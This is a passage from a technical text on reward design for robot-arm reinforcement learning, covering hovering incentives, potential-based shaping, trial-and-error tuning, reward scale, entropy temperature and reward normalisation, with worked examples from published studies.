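*DexLink* (2026), which trains dexterous robot hands, scales its dense terms to add up to at most 1 per step and gives a separate bonus of 10 for completing the task. A policy receiving 0.9 per step would exceed that bonus in 12 steps. If completion ended the episode and the dense terms only measured closeness to the goal, the bonus would be far too small, because the policy could collect more reward by staying near the goal without finishing. However, some of DexLink's terms reward following a reference motion,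 so stopping near the goal would probably lower them. An engineer who copies the weights without the reference motion or the same rule for ending episodes could get a very different result.

### Waiting on simulated and physical arms

In the Lego experiments of Popov and colleagues, for example, the arm sometimes held on to the first brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. This happened even though a stacked brick was clearly worth more than a held one, since episodes didn't end at success and a stacked brick earned 1 per step.

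Suppose 50 steps remain and stacking takes 10 steps without reward. Ignoring discounting, holding the brick earns 12.5 and a successful stack earns 40. If a failed attempt loses the brick, stacking has the higher expected reward only when it succeeds more than 31% of the time, a high rate for a policy that has never done it. The distance term for the held brick can raise the holding reward to as much as 0.5 per step, and the threshold to 62.5%. But it also leads the policy to bring the brick to the right place, where an attempt is much more likely to succeed. In the experiments, the version with this term learned the whole task, while the version with rewards only for reaching, grasping and stacking did not get past grasping.

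*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) gives an example from physical arms. Its reward comes from a model that estimates progress from several camera views. The full system adds a potential-based term to a binary success reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Without this form of shaping, the average success rate on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the policy reached states that were nearly good enough and stayed there. This reward isn't hand-written, but a hand-written progress score could cause the same problem.

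The paper attributes this to rewarding the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ runs from 0 to 1. With discounting, the return under that reward is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γ·Φ(s₂) + γ²·Φ(s₃) + …].

At γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to giving the arm a reward of 1% of its current progress at every step. If finishing is certain to work, it still yields slightly more reward than waiting. From a progress of 0.9, success adds 0.1. If a failed push sets the arm back to 0.5, pushing is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 80% of the time. A separate success reward of 1 would lower that threshold to about 27%. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain such a large drop, and errors in the learned progress score may have contributed.

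One reason to prefer potential-based shaping is that it removes the reward for waiting. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) combines potential-based shaping with a binary reward for real-world manipulation to avoid reward exploitation.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Engineers usually find problems like these by training a policy, watching it fail and changing the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The paper then studied the results of this approach in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or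 not.

Thirty people, mostly students, with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The sparse reward would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added shaping. For 53%, the best policy under their final reward did not do the task properly in at least some layouts. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. An engineer who tests a robot arm's reward from only one starting position could miss the same kind of error.

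One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. As in the hovering problem, the best policy under this reward is to stay in one place, here at the water, and keep drinking. Drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step, while an agent that goes for food may become thirsty on the way and receive −1. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose their numbers by comparing how good individual states were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

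Rewards that worked with one set-up often failed with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards using Q-learning with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The correlation between the rankings of the rewards at the two discount factors was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With one reward, the agent was fed for an average of about 232,000 steps over a training run using the algorithm DDQN, and 107 using A2C. The researchers call this overfitting, because the reward is tailored to one algorithm or its settings.

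Participants overfitted their rewards too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and chose one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is somewhat harsh, since it did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen for the reward.

A grid with four reward values is far simpler than a robot arm, so the percentages probably don't carry over, but the dependence on the discount factor should, because γ determines how much a delayed reward is worth. An engineer who changes γ, the algorithm or the episode limit should therefore recheck a reward that worked before. In published comparisons, a dense reward tuned with one algorithm may also make another algorithm look worse than it is.

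### Signs that a policy is exploiting the reward

A return that rises while the success rate stays flat is the clearest warning that a policy is exploiting its reward. To detect this, the engineer needs a success measure that doesn't depend on the shaping terms, such as the live USB connection or a person checking some of the attempts. The ball that hit the side of the cup would have looked like progress on a plot of the return alone.

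A policy that does well early in training may still exploit its reward later. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often achieved a higher written reward but did worse at the intended task than less capable ones. In some cases, the behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of capability. A larger network or a longer training run could therefore expose a flaw in the reward that a weaker policy never found.

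Long episodes close to the goal are another sign. They can be tracked by counting the steps per episode that the plug spends within 5 mm of the opening without going in. If this count grows while more and more episodes run to the time limit, the policy may be hovering. It may also be unable to insert the plug, which calls for a different solution.

To tell whether the fault lies in the reward or in the learning, the engineer can steer the arm by hand through a few attempts: a normal insertion, a slow one, hovering until the time limit, jamming against the casing and triggering the safety stop. The training code can then compute the discounted return of each. If hovering scores higher than a normal insertion, the reward is wrong and more training won't help. If the insertion scores highest, the problem is more likely to be the search or the policy's skill. The check takes only a few minutes,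 so it is also worth doing before the first training run.

It also helps to log each term separately, because one may dominate the sum. In Schoettler and colleagues' dense reward for USB insertion, the main distance term is −1 when the plug is 10 mm from its seat, and pressing with 10 N subtracts another 1. Pushing the plug 5 mm deeper adds only 0.5 per step, so the arm does better in the short term by easing off. At 1 mm, the force penalty is ten times the distance penalty. The force term changes sign after insertion, but until then it penalizes pressing. These forces are illustrative, but they show how a weight that is reasonable at the start of the path can be too large near the end.

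A reward term's influence on the policy depends on how much the term changes between the behaviours the arm could choose, so its average size can be misleading. For example, a constant penalty of −5 per step may make up most of the return, but it doesn't favour one movement over another if the episode length is fixed.

### Early feedback and costs that a success label misses

Dense rewards remain popular because they can make learning possible when a sparse reward provides no learning signal. In the Lego experiments, the policy made no progress on the full task with the sparse reward alone. With the complete set of stage and distance terms, it learned the task in under 10 million steps, which Popov and colleagues equate to less than ten hours on 16 robots. The sparse reward also worked when they started episodes at points along a successful attempt, but this required a policy that could already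 do the task.

Kober and Peters used a graded reward to train a real arm to catch a ball. The robot first caught it after 42 to 45 attempts, did so regularly after about 75 and never missed after 100. A binary reward would have been zero for roughly the first 40 attempts, so it would not have distinguished a near miss from a wild throw.

Two recent projects report similar benefits from learned dense rewards. On ten simulated tasks, Robo-Dopamine reached about the same final success rate as a sparse-reward method (81.0% against 79.9%), but it took 395 attempts to reach 80% of its final rate, compared with 560 for the sparse-reward method. On eight physical tasks, it reached 95.2% against 68.0%, but the sparse-reward method also used a different training procedure, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. *DenseReward* (2026) kept a task-completion reward and added a learned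 progress term while adapting a large pretrained model on a real arm. The policy improved after about 20 practice attempts at stacking cups and 10 at putting a ball in a basket. With ten test trials per policy, small differences could easily be due to chance.

A dense reward can also penalize things that a success label doesn't measure, such as the force of an insertion. In the Res-HIL experiments, for example, a force penalty might have made the HIL-SERL policy less likely to push the vent lid straight through its opening.

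The form of a force penalty matters as well as its weight. A linear penalty is the same for 40 N over one step as for 4 N over ten steps. Squaring the force makes the penalty for the short, hard blow ten times as large, which is closer to how damage usually works. Kober and Peters used a steeper penalty when their arm learned to swing up a pendulum with limited torque. It was 0.14 at half the maximum torque and 0.75 at 90%, and it grew without bound as the torque approached the limit.

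An engineer can add a force penalty to a binary reward without adding a distance term. Like the gripper penalty in HIL-SERL, it has to stay small compared with the success reward. If inserting a plug takes 20 N for ten steps and the success reward is 1, a linear penalty above about 0.005 per newton per step means the policy gets a higher return by never pushing.

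## Shaping that keeps the task's best policy unchanged

An engineer can keep the early feedback of a distance term and still remove the reward for hovering near the socket. Potential-based shaping does this by rewarding changes in a score instead of the score itself. The score, Φ(s), is the potential of state s. For the USB plug, it might be 0 at the start, 0.3 just above the opening and 0.5 halfway in. At every step, the arm gets the task's own reward plus

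F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the movement and s′ the state after it.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever function of the state the engineer chooses for Φ. It also shows that no other kind of added term is safe in every task, though a different term can be harmless in a particular task, as a small gripper penalty often is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every reward change that preserves the optimal policies.

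### How the shaping rewards cancel

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T·Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)·Φ(s_(T−1))].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. The shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every attempt that begins in s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Similarly, at any later state s, the critic learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q(s, a), and because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action doesn't change.

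The next table shows an insertion that takes three movements, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success. The potential is 0 once the plug is seated, because the episode is over.

| Movement | Task reward | Shaping reward | Shaping reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to just above the opening | 0 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Above the opening to halfway in | 0 | 0.195 | 0.193 |
| Halfway in to fully seated | 1 | −0.5 | −0.490 |

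The last column adds up to zero, so the return is 0.98 with or without shaping. But with shaping, the arm gets feedback from its first movement, and its reward for the last movement is 0.5 instead of 1.

### Why the formula needs the discount factor

It is tempting to reward the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), such as the number of millimetres by which a movement brought the plug closer. Without discounting, the two formulas are identical. With γ = 0.99, an arm that raises its potential by 0.5 and then lowers it again earns

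0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = +0.005,

because the loss comes one step later and counts for less. Repeating this loop for 200 steps earns 0.22. The arm does even better by putting off the way back. After 50 steps at the higher potential, the loss counts for only 0.30, so the arm keeps 0.20. Putting it off until the end of the episode produces the stagnation that *Robo-Dopamine* reported on physical arms.

With γ in the formula, the arm gains nothing by looping. Going from a potential of 0.4 to 0.9 and back earns it −0.008, the same as standing still at 0.4 for two steps. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack this form, and described ways to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

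A distance-based potential rewards an arm more for approaching the seat than for standing still, though a plot of the rewards can look wrong. If Φ is minus the distance in millimetres, an arm that stands still earns +0.5 per step at 50 mm from the seat but only +0.1 at 10 mm. Moving from 50 mm to 49 mm earns +1.49.

### Episodes that end near the goal

The term left after cancelling, γ^T·Φ(s_T), disappears only if the episode goes on forever. Robot episodes end, so the arm's return includes the discounted potential of its last state. The next table again uses a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.9 right beside the opening and 1 when the plug is seated.

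| Behaviour | Return without shaping | Return with the final potential kept | Return with Φ = 0 at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats the plug at step 100 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Trips the force limit beside the opening at step 15 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Hovers beside the opening until step 200 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

If the arm keeps its final potential, ramming the casing is worth slightly more than a careful insertion. Setting Φ to zero in every state that ends the episode fixes this. The step that trips the force limit then earns −0.9. This only takes back what the arm earned on the way there, so discouraging safety stops still requires a separate penalty.

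Timeouts need different treatment if the arm could have carried on. In that case the critic's target includes its discounted estimate for the next state, γ·Q(s′, a′). With shaping, this term already contains −γ·Φ(s′), which cancels the γ·Φ(s′) in the shaping reward. The engineer should therefore keep the next state's potential when the target includes the critic's estimate and set it to zero when it doesn't, because a mismatch changes the task.

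### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, and an arm may still be far from it after an hour of training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as adding Φ to the initial value estimates. The potential is therefore an initial guess at the values the critic will learn.

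The ideal guess is the true value of each state, which is γ^(n−1) when the terminal reward is 1 and the best policy would succeed in n steps. Every correct movement then earns 0 and every wasted one earns slightly less than 0, so the arm can choose well by looking one step ahead. A poor guess slows learning because the arm has to collect the experience that corrects it.

Even with a reasonable potential, useful movements can earn negative rewards. At γ = 0.98, raising the potential from 0.90 to 0.91 earns −0.008. Standing still earns −0.018, so the arm should still move, but the difference is small. Backing out of a jam is harder to learn. *Beyond Pixels* warns that its shaping penalises a robot for partly withdrawing a jammed peg to try another angle. If withdrawing lowers the potential from 0.6 to 0.4, it earns −0.20 at γ = 0.99, while staying jammed earns −0.006. The best policy still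 withdraws, since the arm regains the lost reward as it reinserts the peg. But a critic trained on data with no recoveries can't predict that gain, so the policy may stay in the jam.

Measurement noise is another problem. If the error in Φ has a standard deviation of 0.05, each shaping reward has an error of about 0.07. An insertion that takes 100 steps raises the potential by only about 0.01 per step, so the critic would need around 50 examples of a movement to reduce the average error to the size of that progress. N-step returns help because the errors at intermediate states cancel if each state keeps the same estimate.

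The proof also requires Φ to depend only on the current state. Suppose a camera-based system scores the same plug position at 0.7 after one approach and 0.5 after another. If the arm usually pushed after the first approach and waited after the second, the critic subtracts more from the value of pushing than from the value of waiting. It then undervalues pushing by 0.2 relative to waiting, which can reverse how the two actions rank. Giving the critic the history that Φ depends on would prevent this.

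### A potential learned from demonstrations of peg insertion

In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) learned a potential from recorded demonstrations of the task. One version used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces imitations of the data and a discriminator learns to score real examples above the imitations. The potential was the discriminator's score multiplied by a constant, so movements that resembled the demonstrations had a high potential.

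This potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The critic learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted now differs between actions. Wu and colleagues corrected for this by adding Φ(s, a) back whenever they updated the policy. Before the critic has learned anything, the policy follows Φ alone and imitates the demonstrations. As the critic improves, the sum approaches the true value of each action. Without this correction, the shaping reward would train the policy for a different task.

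Wu and colleagues tested the GAN version on a physical Franka arm, which had to insert a peg from a fixed starting pose. The reward was 0 with the peg in the hole, −0.5 with the peg above it and −1 otherwise, so even the unshaped reward gave some guidance. With the learned potential, the arm found a good policy in about 200 episodes of 100 steps each. With TD3, the same algorithm without the potential, it never found the hole. But TD3 also had no demonstrations, so the test can't show whether shaping works better than putting the demonstrations in the replay buffer.

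The arm's performance later got worse. According to Wu and colleagues, the policy was shifting toward a straighter path to save time, and the peg hit the holder more often. They suggest penalizing contact, which would deliberately change the task.

Their training method handles the end of an episode correctly. Every episode ran to the time limit, and the published algorithm always includes the critic's estimate for the next state, so the final potential cancels.

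The best evidence that shaping from flawed demonstrations does no lasting harm comes from a simplified simulation of the peg task. Some of the demonstrations lifted the peg too high, and others pushed it away from the best path. Policies trained with the learned potentials still reached the best solution. When Wu and colleagues instead added an imitation term to the training objective, the result depended on the term's weight. In a harder simulation, the GAN version of the learned potentials succeeded in only four of five runs.

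### Progress estimated from camera images

*Robo-Dopamine* uses an estimate of task progress between 0 and 1 as the potential. A vision-language model trained on about 3,400 hours of robot and human video makes this estimate by comparing images from before and after a movement. If the movement helped, the model predicts what share of the remaining work it completed. For example, if progress was 0.6 and the model predicts 50%, the new estimate is 0.8. The system averages three estimates, one based on the previous progress, one on an image of the start and one on an image of the goal.

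One demonstration is enough to adapt this model to a new task, but training the policy takes more human help. According to the appendix, the physical experiments used ConRFT, an algorithm that starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets an operator correct unsafe movements. The experiments covered eight tasks on one- and two-armed robots, including inserting a block, completing a circuit and capping a pen.

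The sparse-reward method needed 183 attempts to reach about 54% success, which is 80% of its final rate of 68.0%. The shaped method needed 150 attempts to reach about 76%, which is 80% of its final rate of 95.2%. The main text names different algorithms for the two methods, but the appendix suggests that both used ConRFT. If so, the reward probably accounts for most of the difference.

The formula matches the theorem, but the system doesn't fully meet the theorem's conditions. The estimate based on previous progress depends on the path the robot took, so the same state can have different potentials. Using only the start image or only the goal image would avoid this, but it lowered the average success rate on three physical tasks from 85.0% to 65.7% and 62.5%, respectively. On these tasks, a more accurate potential apparently helped more than meeting the theorem's conditions exactly.

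The end of the episode also matters. In the proof, the final potential vanishes over an endless episode, but the paper gives no rule for setting it to zero when a real episode ends. Suppose the robot's progress is 0.94, it has time for one last push, and a failed push would set it back to 0.5. Under the task's own reward, the push is worthwhile if it has any chance of success. If the training code drops the critic's estimate at the time limit but keeps the final potential, the push is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 29% of the time.

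Shaping can't correct a wrong success signal either. The system gives the success reward when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so the theorem guarantees only that shaping keeps the best policy for that criterion. In a separate test that used a different rule for judging the outcome, the model misclassified 13 of 180 recorded attempts. A policy could exploit such errors, as it could with any faulty success check.

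### Learned programs as potentials

*Beyond Pixels* learns its potential from five demonstrations without training a large reward model on them. A tracker follows points on the gripper, the object and the target in 3D. A language model then writes a short program that turns these positions into a progress score, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in the program. Programs rank higher if their score rises over a demonstration and gives few negative shaping rewards. The search takes one to eight hours per task, but the robot doesn't have to move during that time.

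The tests on a physical Franka arm used the same learning algorithm, RLPD, with each reward. The robot had five demonstrations for the peg and the box, and 20 for the light bulb. The table gives the number of successes in 20 tests.

| Task | Reward | After 20 minutes | After 40 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | Sparse | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | Sparse plus potential | 20 | 20 | 20 |
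| Opening a box | Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Sparse plus potential | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Sparse plus potential | 0 | 3 | 9 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than Wu and colleagues' comparison does, and the differences on the peg and the box are too large to be due to chance in the test trials. But the sparse baseline had little help, and more demonstrations or a few corrections might have reduced the gap. With the same algorithm and normally 20 demonstrations, SERL learned its peg insertion from a sparse reward in 19 minutes, although the tasks differ.

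The learned program also transferred to new versions of the box task. When the box's position, the camera angle or the box itself changed, new policies succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 tests after 30 minutes of training. Policies trained on the sparse reward never succeeded. However, the program's score could degrade when something blocked the camera's view of the objects.

*Beyond Pixels* also changes the standard formula. Under that formula, if a robot lifts an object and drops it on the last step, the shaping rewards cancel and the return is nearly the same as if the robot had never grasped the object. The paper calls this "potential collapse" and says it makes training unstable. To fix this, the method records the highest milestone the robot has reached and adds a second potential, Ψ, that depends only on this record, so dropping the object doesn't erase the credit for lifting it.

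The record describes past events, but the proof treats it as part of the state, so the theorem still applies to an endless task. An engineer who copies this method should give the record to the critic as an input. In a finite episode, the milestones add γ^T·Ψ to the return, the same kind of leftover term that made ramming the casing worthwhile in the earlier table. The main text gives no rule for removing it. If the code sets both potentials to zero at the end, the two failed attempts again have equal returns, and any benefit must come from how the critic learns. In two simulated tasks, the milestones made learning faster and more stable than the standard formula did, but the physical experiments didn't test them separately.

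Some recent systems reward the level of progress instead of its change. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into stages and gives a reward at every step based on the current stage and the progress within it, with 1 for success. In a three-stage task, waiting at 90% of the last stage earns 0.97 per step, so if success ended the episode, the arm could again earn more by hovering than by finishing. Yang and colleagues report that their method succeeded more often than several others across 14 simulated tasks, so a reward can work well without the guarantee. On real robots, they tested only how the model scored attempts and didn't train a policy.

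### Removing the dense reward during training

Removing a dense reward partway through training also stops it from shaping the final policy. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) calls this Dense2Sparse and tests it on reaching and lifting. The dense reward uses a model's estimate of the state of the scene. After a set number of episodes, the robot gets a reward only for completing the reaching task or a subtask of lifting. Errors in the estimate can therefore mislead the robot early on, but they no longer affect the reward after the switch.

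Switching to the sparse reward partway through training works with any dense reward, including one that isn't a difference in potential. However, the arm must already succeed occasionally by then, or it will still have to find its first success with only the sparse reward. If the dense reward has taught it to hover, it may do worse than an untrained policy because it explores less.

The old reward also remains in the critic's estimates and the replay buffer. If the critic has learned a value of 57 for hovering, as in the earlier example, its new target after the switch is 0.99 × 57, or 56.4. Even if every round of updates moved the estimate all the way to its target, the estimate would take about 400 rounds to fall below 1, the reward for a successful insertion. Recomputing the stored rewards and restarting the critic avoids this delay, but the new critic has to learn from whatever successes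 the buffer contains.

The engineer also has to decide when to switch. Wu and colleagues object similarly to methods that gradually reduce the influence of demonstrations, because someone has to choose how quickly to reduce it. Switching once the robot reaches a set success rate, such as 10 of the last 20 attempts, would be safer than switching after a fixed number of episodes, because a robot that learns slowly would keep its guidance for longer.

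## Setting the reward scale

An engineer who writes a reward with several terms has to choose their relative weights and the overall scale of the sum. The relative weights determine which behaviour earns the most reward. Changing the overall scale doesn't change that ranking, so multiplying the whole reward by ten won't stop an arm from pressing too hard. But the scale can determine whether the algorithm finds the best behaviour. If the critic learns poorly because of the size of its targets, a better force weight won't help.

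Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Learning still changes, because other numbers in the algorithm don't grow with the reward. The usual critic minimises the squared error (Q − y)², where Q is the critic's prediction and y is the target, so its gradient is proportional to Q − y. An untrained critic predicts values near zero, so rewards 1,000 times as large make its first gradients about 1,000 times as large, and the updates can overshoot. Adam, the most common optimiser, cancels much of this difference, but it needs more updates to bring the critic's output up to 1,000 than to 1. With very small rewards, the critic's initial random outputs can be larger than the value of a success, making it hard to detect.

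*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Haomin Luo, 2026) tested the effect of reward scale in Catch, a small simulated game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. A standard algorithm, A2C, plays it almost perfectly at the normal reward scale. Changing the scale did not change the best policy, but A2C's score fell to 0.002 out of 1 when the rewards were multiplied by 1,000, and was also close to zero when they were divided by 1,000.

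### How reward and randomness trade off

The overall size matters most in algorithms that also pay the policy for acting randomly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), on which RLPD builds, maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) + α·H(π(·|s)),

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its movements are, and α is a weight called the temperature. Multiplying the rewards by c gives

c·r + α·H = c·(r + (α/c)·H),

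so a tenfold reward has the same effect on the best policy as a tenth of the temperature. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accordingly defines reward scale as the reciprocal of temperature.

SAC trains the policy to choose each movement with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Suppose the arm can seat the plug with its next movement or waste one step first. With a terminal reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the two choices are worth 1 and 0.99. The table ignores the entropy of later steps.

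| Reward for success | Temperature | Preference for finishing over wasting a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 22,000 to 1 |

In the first row, the arm chooses the two movements almost equally often. In the last two, it almost always finishes, but a policy that favors one movement this strongly early in training stops exploring. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports both problems on a simulated walking robot. With small rewards the policy stayed nearly random, and with large ones it learned quickly at first and then settled on a poor solution. Reward scale was the only setting that had to be tuned for each task in the paper's experiments.

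Entropy can also pay the arm to put off success. With a temperature of 0.1 and an entropy of 3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the bonus is 0.3 per step. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, it adds up to

0.3 × (1 − 0.99^100) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 19,

against a success reward of 1. Three nats is a plausible value for a new policy. If an arm has six action dimensions that each run from −1 to 1, completely random movement has an entropy of 6·ln 2, or about 4.2 nats. As with hovering, finishing at once is best only if the success reward exceeds the payment per step divided by 1 − γ, which is 30 here. The engineer could raise the reward above 30 or lower the temperature below about 0.0033.

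The entropy bonus can also become negative, because the entropy of continuous actions is negative when the policy is precise. At −6 nats and the same temperature, it subtracts 0.6 from the reward at every step. This creates an incentive to end the episode early, even by tripping the force limit.

Both effects occur only if the critic's targets include entropy, as they do in SAC. Luo and colleagues' formulas for HIL-SERL include entropy in the policy's objective but not in the critic's targets. The entropy term then makes individual movements more random without adding to the value of a long episode. Some implementations have a setting for whether the critic's targets include entropy, which an engineer should check before raising the success reward.

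### Automatic temperature tuning

A fixed temperature is hard to choose because the size of the returns differs between tasks and grows as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced it with a target for the average entropy, H̄. The algorithm adjusts α to minimise

α·(H − H̄),

which lowers the temperature when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. If the engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the temperature should settle about ten times higher and the policy should end up the same.

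With this version, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images, or in three hours when it received the valve's measured position. Haarnoja and colleagues report that automatic tuning largely removed the need to adjust settings for each task. But they still wrote the walking reward by hand and had to add penalties for pitching and for extending the front legs under the body, which were the most common causes of failure. Tuning the temperature balances the total reward against randomness but doesn't change how the reward terms are weighted against each other.

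Adjusting α also takes time. If each update changes the logarithm of α by at most 0.0003, going from 1 to 0.01 takes at least 15,000 updates. At one update per step and ten steps a second, that is about 26 minutes of robot time, so the starting value still matters. Under a binary reward, α also has no useful reward signal to balance before the first success. If the policy is more random than the target, α keeps falling until the entropy bonus is so small that even minor errors in the critic can steer the arm.

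The target entropy, H̄, is also a setting. The original formulation requires an entropy of at least H̄, but the update moves the entropy towards H̄ from above as well as below. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) criticises the usual tuning for failing to maximise entropy as intended, and demonstrates a modified version on a real robot that interacts physically with people.

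Replacing the entropy bonus doesn't remove the trade-off. The XQCfD algorithm (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and penalises departures from it, using a fixed temperature to weight the penalty. Doubling the rewards would halve the penalty's weight relative to the reward. When the ordinary entropy bonus replaced this penalty, the policy completely lost its initial skill on six of 11 simulated tasks with binary rewards. On two tasks where the initial policy succeeded only 20–30% of the time, a lower temperature worked better because the policy had to change more. Palenicek and colleagues list the fixed temperature as a limitation.

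### Why binary rewards give the critic an easier target

If the robot receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and the episode ends, and 0 otherwise, every return lies between 0 and 1. If the critic's targets include no entropy term, they also stay in this range as long as its estimates do. An estimate outside the range, such as 3, is then wrong, and the code can clip targets to between 0 and 1 without changing the task.

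A dense reward has a much wider range than a sparse one. In Schoettler and colleagues' reward, the main distance term is −5 per step when the plug is 50 mm above its seat. An arm that stayed there forever would have a return of −500 at γ = 0.99 and −167 at γ = 0.97, so even changing the discount factor rescales the critic's targets. The force term and any bonus widen the range further, and the engineer can't calculate the limits from the formula without knowing how hard the arm will press.

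### Units and weights

A sum of distance, force and success has no natural unit. Take the reward

r = −d − 0.01·f, plus 1 on success,

with the force f in newtons. The table shows each term when the plug is 10 mm from its seat and the arm presses with 5 N.

| Term | Distance in metres | Distance in millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −0.01 | −10 |
| Force | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Success, when it comes | 1 | 1 |

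When distance is measured in metres, the penalty per step for pressing is five times the penalty for being 10 mm away, so only the success reward makes pushing worthwhile. In millimetres, the distance term at that distance is 200 times the force term, so the reward does little to discourage hard pushing. Even the success reward is worth less than being 2 mm closer for one step. Changing the unit multiplies the distance term by 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, so the engineer must divide the distance weight by 1,000 to keep the task the same. Angles cause the same problem, since a tilt of 3 degrees is about 0.05 radians.

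Dividing each measurement by a tolerance removes the units. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a program that rebuilds photographed scenes in a simulator. Its score divides an object's unwanted movement by 2 mm, its rotation by 3 degrees and its overlap with other objects by 0.1 mm. For the plug, the tolerances might be 1 mm sideways, 2 degrees of tilt and 10 N. A plug that is 3 mm off, tilted by 1 degree and pressed with 5 N would then score 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The engineer still has to choose weights, as Chopra and colleagues did, but each weight now represents how bad it is to reach the tolerance on that measurement.

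### Normalising the reward

Running normalisation divides each reward by a measure of how widely recent returns have varied. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it in an algorithm called SimbaV2. They keep a running discounted sum of rewards, G, which restarts with each episode, and scale each reward to

r / max(√(σ² + ε), G_max / L),

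where σ² is the running variance of G, G_max its highest value so far and L the largest return the critic can represent. They don't subtract the average reward, because a constant shift can change the best policy when episodes end early.

The second part of the denominator keeps the targets within the critic's range when the policy becomes consistently good. The returns then vary little, so dividing by their spread alone would inflate the rewards too much. Over 57 simulated control tasks, SimbaV2 had an average score of 0.892, compared with 0.868 without the second part and 0.852 with no reward scaling. The uncertainty in these averages is about as large as the differences. However, on the group of tasks with the most variable rewards, removing the scaling cut the score from 1.62 to 1.40.

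For a terminal 0-or-1 reward, G is 1 on successful steps and 0 on all others. If one step in 2,000 is a success, σ is about 0.022, and dividing by it scales the success reward to 45. Once the policy succeeds every 50 steps, σ is 0.14 and the scaled reward falls to 7. The critic then has to revise its estimates although the task hasn't changed. With the safeguard and L = 5, the denominator stays at 0.2 until successes come more often than every 24 steps. Until then, normalisation only multiplies the reward by five, a constant the engineer could choose directly.

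*K-Score* (2026) makes a similar criticism of running averages, which can become unreliable when the distribution of rewards shifts during learning. A replay buffer that stores scaled rewards adds to the problem, because old and new successes then have different values. Storing raw rewards and scaling them when sampling a batch avoids this mismatch. Palenicek and colleagues instead calculate the statistics from demonstrations before training. This keeps the scale fixed, but careful demonstrations may contain none of the large forces that a dense reward will later penalise.

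These methods divide the whole sum by one number, so they don't correct the relative weights of its terms. They also cancel any constant factor applied earlier. When Chopra and colleagues trained simulated robots, they divided a dense score of up to 10 by 10 before normalising it, but this division makes little difference once the normalisation statistics settle. Normalising each term separately changes the weights throughout training. For example, as the arm learns to press gently, the force varies less, so the penalty per newton rises.

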